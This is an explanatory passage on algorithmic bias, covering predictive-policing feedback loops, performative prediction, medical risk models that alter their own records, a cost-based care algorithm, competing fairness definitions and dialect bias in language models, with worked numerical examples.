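Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. They then ran a predictive policing algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two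 groups used drugs at similar rates.

The algorithm produced that result by reproducing a pattern already in the records, which does not require a feedback loop. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest then widened over time.

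PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that residents' willingness to report crimes also varies between neighbourhoods, so other police data are biased too. She added that the loop would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. She is right, but the loop's strength depends on the 20 per cent figure, which was assumed rather than measured.

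### Two districts with equal crime

The rule for assigning patrols can greatly affect later crime records, as a small example shows. Two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but old records list 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. The police have ten patrols a day, each patrol discovers one crime wherever it goes, and residents report nothing. The table gives the total recorded crimes for North and South, with North's share in brackets.

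| Rule | Start | After 1 day | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patrols go to the district with more records | 60 : 40 (60%) | 70 : 40 (64%) | 160 : 40 (80%) | 1,060 : 40 (96%) |
| Patrols are split in proportion to records | 60 : 40 (60%) | 66 : 44 (60%) | 120 : 80 (60%) | 660 : 440 (60%) |

Sending every patrol to North soon makes South look almost free of crime. Splitting patrols in proportion to recorded crime never corrects the original error either. Six patrols find six crimes in North and four find four in South, so each day's new records appear to confirm the old ones.

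*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the proportional rule as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls for North and 40 black ones for South. Each day someone draws a ball, sends one officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

With equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles, but chance and the starting balls determine where. The final share follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution. It averages 60 per cent and falls between about 50 and 70 per cent in 19 cases out of 20. If the urn started with only six red balls and four black ones, that range would widen to between about 30 and 86 per cent.

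If the crime rates of two districts differ at all, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other. The second district has only 52 per cent of the crime but eventually gets all the patrols.

With rates that close, however, the process would be far too slow to matter. The ratio between the two districts' records grows only as the eleventh root of the number of records in the busier one. If each district started with 50 records, the busier one would need more than a trillion records before it got 90 per cent of the patrols. The process is much faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. In a simulation with both conditions, based on the Oakland data, nearly all patrols went to one district within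 1,000 days.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, the one with more should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. When the simulation counted only crimes discovered by patrols, that district eventually received all of them. If reported crimes get equal weight and residents report accurately, the researchers' formula gives that district 59.9 per cent, which is still slightly too high.

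Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard more of the discovered crimes from places that get more patrols. With a 60 to 40 split, the software keeps each new record from North with a probability of 40 per cent and each one from South with a probability of 60 per cent. On average, this adds the same number to both districts:

North: 6 × 0.4 = 2.4

South: 4 × 0.6 = 2.4

North keeps its original lead of 20 records, but as the totals grow, its share falls to 57 per cent after 10 days and 52 per cent after 100. When the researchers applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm in 300 year-long simulations, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct share.

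The correction only works if every district gets some patrols. If all ten go to North, the software discards everything they find and gets no data about South. The correction also assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both places. If officers search people more readily in North, North's recorded crime will still be too high.

### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution, D. In their theory the distribution is D(θ), where θ stands for the weights of the model in use. Developers repeatedly retrain the model on the data that its previous version helped to produce:

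θ<sub>t+1</sub> = the weights with the lowest average error on data from D(θ<sub>t</sub>)

A model is stable if retraining returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model under three conditions:

- The data do not react too strongly, so a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.
- The error measure is smooth, so a small change in the data or the weights does not abruptly change how the weights should be adjusted.
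- The error measure is strongly convex. Plotted against the weights, it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and not like a trough with a flat bottom.

The first condition has an exact limit, ε < γ/β. Here ε is how strongly the data react to the model, γ is how sharply the bowl-shaped error curves, and β is how fast the slope of the error can change. Each retraining then changes the weights by at most εβ/γ times the previous change. If that factor is one half, successive changes might be 8, 4, 2 and 1.

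If a model's predictions change the data too strongly, retraining may never produce a stable model. A traffic app might predict that one of two roads will be clear and send every driver there, causing a jam. The next day it recommends the other road, and that one jams too. Sending all patrols to the district with more records is similarly abrupt, because one extra record can move every patrol.

A stable model can also be wrong about the world and produce unfair results. If the police retrain on each day's new records, the proportional rule makes a 60 to 40 split stable, but a 90 to 10 split would be equally stable. (Here εβ/γ is exactly 1, and the theorem guarantees a single stable model only when it is below 1.) The model predicts the records perfectly, but North gets more patrols than its crime justifies.

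Even when all three conditions hold, the model's predictions may cause part of the outcome they predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Their biased-coin example can be adapted to this case. Suppose 70 per cent of a group would default if the bank predicted a 50 per cent risk, and each additional point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the actual risk. A prediction of 70 per cent then leads to a default rate of 74 per cent. Retraining raises the prediction to 74, which leads to a rate of 74.8, and with further retraining both figures settle at 75. That prediction is correct, but 5 of the 75 points exist only because the bank predicted a risk above 50 per cent.

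Minimising the error directly would not help these customers. A prediction of 83 per cent would have a lower average squared error than the stable prediction, even though only 77 per cent would default, because the additional defaults make the group easier to predict. However, Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is close to the model with the lowest error when predictions have only a weak effect on the data.

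### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas where either an algorithm or a human analyst had forecast burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. The source of the forecasts was picked at random, and the officers did not know which it was.

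In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on the other days. The table gives the share of black and Latino people among the black, Latino and white people arrested. The researchers adjusted the North Hollywood total because that division had fewer algorithm days.

| Division | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
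|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% of 1,016 | 80.0% of 1,092 |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% of 1,614 | 72.4% of 1,531 |
| Southwest | 96.1% of 2,840 | 97.3% of 2,702 |

Neither the racial make-up of arrests nor the total number of arrests in any division differed significantly. Within the target areas, however, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326 across the three divisions. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime stayed the same or fell. That is plausible, but they counted all types of crime, including any that officers discovered themselves. If extra patrols added to the crime count, dividing arrests by that count would hide part of the effect.

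According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders conducted the study, so they had an interest in the result. The random assignment still makes it much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. It shows that the algorithm did not noticeably change who was arrested compared with the analysts' choices. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether arrests were already biased under both methods. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

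The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so crimes recorded on one kind of day could influence the forecasts for both. A bias that built up over months would have affected both kinds of day, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

The trial and the simulations are compatible because they concern different data. The trial covered burglaries and car thefts, most of which victims report, whereas the simulations mainly concern crimes that officers discover. Brantingham and colleagues wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" if police applied such methods to arrests or to crimes where officers have more discretion.

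### Police forecasts in 2026

Police still use both kinds of forecasting. In *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, Jillian Snider describes forecasting where crime will occur as a natural extension of sending patrols to known trouble spots, a practice supported by strong evidence. She considers the results of other applications more mixed.

Some recent uses rely on personal data. The US Border Patrol runs units that analyse people's financial activity and pass information to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime, according to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Techdirt's *predictive policing*. This could easily create a feedback loop. Officers find contraband only in the cars they search, so if the results help to choose the next drivers, the system's new data will come mostly from the kinds of people it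 already selects.

The Home Office announced in January 2026 that it would invest £115 million in PoliceAI, a programme for all 43 police forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. Little of that money may go to forecasting, since the programme mainly aims to speed up investigations and reduce paperwork, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). The campaign group Liberty says that British police use algorithms to predict where and when crimes will happen, who will commit them and who the victims might be. Liberty's *I Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent testing before police use any such system and continuous monitoring afterwards.

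### Medical warnings that prevent the illness

A medical warning can affect the records in the opposite way, because a successful warning prevents the event it predicted. In the earlier example of 100 patients, a risk score sent 17 alerts and identified eight of the ten patients who became seriously ill. Suppose doctors act on the alerts and prevent six of those eight illnesses.

| | Doctors ignore the alerts | Doctors act on them |
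|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by illness | 8 of 17 (47%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Ill patients who had triggered an alert | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The score is as accurate as before and six patients are better off, but the score looks much less accurate in the hospital's records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that the more illness a model helps to prevent, the more the records understate its accuracy.

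A model retrained on these records can learn that patients with alarming readings usually stay well, and so give them lower scores. If doctors then no longer treat these patients early, more of them will fall ill.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated how predictions alter later data, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They kept sensitivity at 90 per cent and measured changes in specificity. A model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after one retraining. One model can also alter the data used to train another. When the simulated hospitals were already using a model for kidney injury, a new model for deaths lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity, because preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths.

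The ranges are wide because the results depend on how often doctors follow a warning and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of the patients whose care a prediction has influenced, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

A harmful model can look better than before. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

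Suppose 50 patients have slow-growing tumours and 50 have fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 35 patients with slow-growing tumours and 20 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, the number of survivors with fast-growing tumours falls to 10. Ten more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

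Such a policy can also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital withholds ECMO from stem-cell transplant patients because of a model's forecast, their survival rate stays low, and the hospital may never find out that newer versions of the treatment could save them.

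Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed a simple setting and found that if a model's predicted risks are correct both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has made no difference to patients. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or changing treatment had no effect. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated, though it can also lose calibration for many other reasons.

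They suggest that successful prevention might help explain poor results like those of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan, but it could account for only a small part of them. The model's true sensitivity could have been 80 per cent only if nearly all of its apparent false alerts were cases of sepsis that doctors prevented.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that gives the model to a random subset of clinicians. A hospital can also withhold the predictions for a random sample of patients and use their records to check the model's accuracy. But once staff rely on the predictions, the patients in that sample may receive worse care.

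## A health-care algorithm that used cost as a measure of need

Medical bills understate illness among people who receive less care. In 2019 researchers showed that a widely used US algorithm had learned this bias. It predicted medical costs accurately for both black and white patients, but hospitals used its predictions to decide who needed extra care.

### From insurance claims to extra care

Many US hospitals run programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white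 patients from 2013 to 2015.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data for each patient, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

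Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

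To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, which could not be known in advance, and never replaced a black patient with a sicker white one.

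### Accurate about cost, biased about need

The algorithm did well at the task its developer had set. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. In the notation statisticians use for averages, the first of these conditions roughly held and the second did not:

E[cost | score, black] = E[cost | score, white]

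E[illness | score, black] = E[illness | score, white]

The same score can't indicate both equal cost and equal need across races if equally sick black and white patients cost different amounts. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, along with lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors.

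An accurate prediction can be biased. As a simplified example, suppose each chronic illness leads to $1,000 of care a year for a white patient and $750 for a black patient.

| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted cost | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Actual cost | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The model predicts both patients' costs exactly, so it ranks them equally even though one is sicker. A hospital that compared predicted with actual costs every month, separately for each group, would find no error and no drift. If black patients gained equal access to care, the second patient's costs would rise to $4,000, and the comparison might set off an alarm about the model just as the inequality disappeared.

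Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this label choice bias in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide for hospitals and insurers. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict. They warn that no automated check can detect a badly chosen label, because a person first has to state what the algorithm should predict.

### Changing the target

To test how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3 per cent of each model's scores.

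| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for about a quarter less of all spending. The programmes are partly meant to save money, but they do this mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost is a more relevant measure for a hospital than total cost. On that measure, the illness model did almost as well as the total-cost model. Although using cost was normal in the industry, total cost was therefore a poor target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

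The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The researchers describe this as a small correction, but by their own test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most illnesses at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

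### The developer's response and later work

The researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3.7 million patients and confirmed that black patients had more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores, with an excess of 48,772. Together they tried a prediction target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a later version, but it is unclear whether the company released one.

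The study did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied publicly that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do," and that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. The claim about cost was true, as the study had found, but it did not address the hospitals' use of predicted cost to judge need.

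The team then looked for similar faults at other hospitals, insurers and agencies. According to the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, algorithms with badly chosen targets were far more common than those that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some group. One example is a triage scale used in nearly every US emergency department, which ranks patients partly by how many resources they are likely to use. Another is software that predicts missed appointments. It learns from all past absences, so it can't distinguish patients who chose not to come from those who had no transport. Because the organisations had agreed to work with the team, these cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is overall.

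Predicting illness doesn't remove all of the bias either, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The guide recommends checking several measures of need against each other. One of the team's partners wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had the blood test. A model that treated a missing result as normal would have overlooked any of them who were ill. The partner instead trained a model only on tested patients, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to untested patients with high scores.

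Giving a model more information can also make this kind of bias worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to examine which risk factors a model should include when its target is only a stand-in for the real outcome. An input does harm if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is related to the stand-in and the real outcome in opposite directions. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker than others but cost less because they go less often. Including distance would then improve the model's predictions of cost but make its predictions of need worse.

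### Where bias comes from

Cost was a bad target because the records behind it were unequal. Bias can also arise when a group is missing from the data. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through the skin. According to the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, they were less accurate for black patients, probably because their developers had worked mostly with white patients. The oximeters had the right target, and an ordinary comparison of accuracy between groups would reveal the fault.

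Whether cost predictions are biased in the relevant sense also depends on how they are used. These became biased when hospitals used them to rank patients by need. An insurer could use the same predictions to plan next year's budget without treating anyone unfairly.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias in an influential 1996 classification, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, such as unequal access to care. Technical bias comes from technical constraints. Emergent bias arises during use, so a system can acquire it after release even if nobody changes the software. For example, a hospital might introduce a cost-based score when all its patients live nearby and have similar access to care. If it later takes over clinics in a remote area where access is worse, the score will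 start to underrate the needs of patients there.

### Why one definition of neutrality is not enough

Even with the right target and good data, developers still have to decide what equal treatment means, and reasonable definitions conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

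Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements were correct and that the first followed largely from the second. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, FNR the miss rate (the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag) and FPR the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags). Then:

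FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting correct and false flags. The correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the false flags, and dividing the result by 1 − *p* gives the share of non-reoffenders who were falsely flagged. The next table applies the formula to two groups of 100 people, both with a positive predictive value of 60 per cent and a miss rate of 40 per cent.

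| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Missed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Flags that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet non-reoffenders in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. No adjustment can make all three measures equal unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score makes no false flags. In Chouldechova's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values and miss rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share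 of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

There is a good case for each measure. Equal predictive value, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, is useful to the person who reads the score. If a flag were right 80 per cent of the time for one group and 50 per cent for the other, a judge would have a reason to take a defendant's race into account. Obermeyer and colleagues chose a closely related measure, calibration, because the care programme had few places, and a place given to a healthier patient was unavailable to a sicker one.

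Equal error rates protect the people being judged. Suppose courts gave 12 months to everyone rated high-risk and 2 months to everyone else. In the example, people who would never reoffend would serve an average of 6 months in group A and 3 months in group B. Chouldechova proves that, in general, this gap equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates, which here is (12 − 2) × (0.4 − 0.1) = 3 months.

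In an emergency department, the miss rate matters most, because a long wait can be fatal for a patient in danger, while a quick assessment of someone who turns out to be fine does little harm. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* measured this rate at one medical centre and found that the triage scale was much better at catching critical conditions in white patients than in black patients.

A fourth definition, statistical parity, requires a system to select the same share of each group. It suits decisions such as hiring, where under US guidance no group's selection rate should fall below 80 per cent of the highest. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, note that it makes less sense for arrests for violent crime, because men commit more of it. A parity check would also have missed the fault in the cost algorithm. Black patients made up 12 per cent of the hospital's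 records and 18 per cent of the patients selected, so the algorithm would have appeared to favour them.

The simplest proposal is to remove race from the inputs. The cost algorithm already excluded race, but its inputs included past costs and diagnoses, which reflected the same inequality. None of these definitions of fairness protects against a bad target either, because most of them compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and statistical parity does not use outcomes. COMPAS has the same problem, since records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest.

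### Whether an algorithm can be value-free

Philosophers disagree about whether an algorithm could be free of value judgements. On one view, values enter through the data and through how people use the output, while the calculation in between is purely factual. UnitedHealth in effect took a version of this view in its reply.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023) that algorithms are not value-free. A program that learns from examples has to apply what it learns to new cases, and many rules fit the same examples, so its designers need some further reason to prefer one. They also have to decide how much evidence is enough to classify someone as high-risk, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Johnson treats the COMPAS dispute as a case of this problem. More data would make the score more accurate, but people would still have to judge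 whether a needless detention is worse than a missed reoffender.

In *Algorithmic Bias: Senses, Sources, Solutions* (2021), Sina Fazelpour and David Danks treat bias as a systematic deviation from some standard, which may be statistical or moral. The cost algorithm could therefore be nearly unbiased by a statistical standard and biased by a moral one without contradiction. Arguments about bias are easier to settle once people have named their standard, though they may still disagree about which one should apply.

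For deployed systems, Johnson has a stronger case than the defenders of value-free algorithms, because a hospital can't use a model without choosing a target and a threshold. Setting the cutoff at the 97th percentile, for example, was a judgement about how to share out scarce nursing care. The defenders are right that how well a model predicts cost is a matter of fact once developers have fixed the target, the data and the measure of error.

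### Fairness at another hospital or in a later year

A system that treats groups equally in one place may not do so in another. As with the sepsis alerts, the share of flags that are right (the predictive value) changes with how common an illness is, so it can change for one group and not another. Suppose a score flags 60 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones in two groups. If 20 per cent of each group fall ill, 60 per cent of the flags are right in both. At a second hospital where half of the first group fall ill, 86 per cent of that group's flags are right, even though the error rates are still equal across the groups.

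Real differences between hospitals are harder to analyse because several things change at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied models for skin conditions and for electronic health records. They used statistical tests to identify which relationships in the data had changed between settings, for example whether patients with the same condition still had similar records once age was taken into account. Whether a correction works depends strongly on the kind of shift, and the real shifts were often more complex than researchers usually assume. A hospital therefore can't rely on a method just because it has been proved to preserve fairness under one simple type of shift.

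A model can often infer a patient's race, sex or age from medical images. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) covers X-rays, skin images and eye scans, including six collections of chest X-rays from around the world. The models used this demographic information as a shortcut when classifying diseases. Developers could correct the resulting gaps between groups on the original data, but the corrected models were often no longer the fairest at new sites. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to do better there.

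Fairness can also change over time at the same institutions, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) calls fairness drift. The largest test is *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), which covers 1.7 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict deaths, pneumonia and readmissions within 30 days of surgery. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing patients by race and sex.

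The gaps between groups changed over the decade, both in the original models and in versions that the researchers kept up to date. Updating affected overall accuracy more than the gaps. When the gaps were drifting, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made them worse. Even when the gaps were stable, an update could widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. The researchers updated the models to maintain performance for the whole population, as most hospitals would. A hospital that does so would have to compare the groups again after every update, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

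## Dialect, names and political questions across successive language models

When researchers updated surgical risk models to keep them accurate, the gaps between groups changed as a side effect. Developers of language models try to reduce bias directly, through training that rewards acceptable answers, but newer versions have not been consistently less biased. Models' statements about race have become much more favourable, but their judgments of people's dialect have improved much less. In tests with names on job applications, the bias has changed direction.

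### Associations learned from word patterns

A language model learns associations from which words appear in similar contexts. This is easiest to see in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Suppose a program counts how often four words appear near "gift" and near "pain".

| Word | Near "gift" | Near "pain" |
|---|---|---|
| rose | 12 | 5 |
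| wasp | 5 | 12 |
| lovely | 10 | 0 |
| nasty | 0 | 10 |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between "rose" and "lovely" is 0.92 (12/13), and between "rose" and "nasty" it is 0.38 (5/13). The program now associates "rose" with "lovely", although it never counted how often the two words occur together.

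In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues based a bias test on this measure. They adapted it from a psychological test that infers people's associations from their reaction times, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022). Let *A* be a set of pleasant words and *B* a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a word *w* with *A* rather than *B* is:

s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

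In the example, this is 0.54 for "rose" and −0.54 for "wasp". The test adds up the values for all the flowers and subtracts the total for all the insects, which here gives 1.08. A neutral result would be zero. To check whether chance could explain the difference, researchers use a permutation test, which *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) includes in the method. They shuffle the words between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

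Caliskan and colleagues also ran the test on people's names and found that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports the same pattern with a larger set of emotional words. Even without insults in the text, this would happen if one group's names appeared more often in crime reports.

The test suits models that store one fixed vector per word. In newer models, a word's vector changes with the sentence, so later versions of the test insert the words into template sentences, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes. Developers also train current models on human preferences, so an association in the original training text does not necessarily affect an assistant's answers.

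### The same message in two dialects

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people by their dialect when nobody mentions race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the translation changes only "be" to "am" in those words.

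The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. They then compared the two dialects:

score = average of log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2 per cent after the version in one dialect and 1 per cent after the version in the other, its score for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69. A neutral model would score zero, because both versions have the same meaning. A second test gave similar results using unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is closer to how people write.

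The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives it favoured most were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When it had only dialect to go on, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Psychologists recorded Americans' stereotypes about African Americans in studies between 1933 and 2012. The models' stated views were closest to the 2012 results. Their judgments from dialect alone were closest to the 1933 results, and even more negative than those.

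Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about speakers. The models associated speakers of African American English less with almost any job, and least with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist or professor. The researchers also asked the models to decide two imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant.

| Decision | African American English | Standard English |
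|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death, not life, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

No court decides cases this way, so the percentages are not estimates of real harm. But a defendant's grammar has no bearing on guilt, so any consistent gap is hard to defend. The researchers also found that the results were not explained by a general bias against all dialects or against all departures from standard English.

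The comparison between GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, and GPT-3.5, which did, was meant to show what that training had changed. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging from dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

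Only the first change was statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training teaches models to hide their racism. A simpler description is that the training improved the answers it covered and did not change the others. The comparison also uses only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who tested only the models' stated views would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

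### Dialect in later models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each model rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. All three gave the standard versions better ratings on nearly every trait. When they rated each tweet alone, most gaps were small to moderate.

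The gaps generally grew when a model was given both versions of a tweet side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised gap was about 52 per cent larger. This matters for hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants against each other. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not reduce the gaps, and in side-by-side comparisons it increased them for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. These results seem to conflict with those of Hofmann and colleagues, who found that openly mentioning race produced favourable answers, but the two studies used different prompts. Hofmann and colleagues asked for opinions about African Americans, which developers have an obvious reason to train for, while Kondapally and colleagues only added the name of a dialect.

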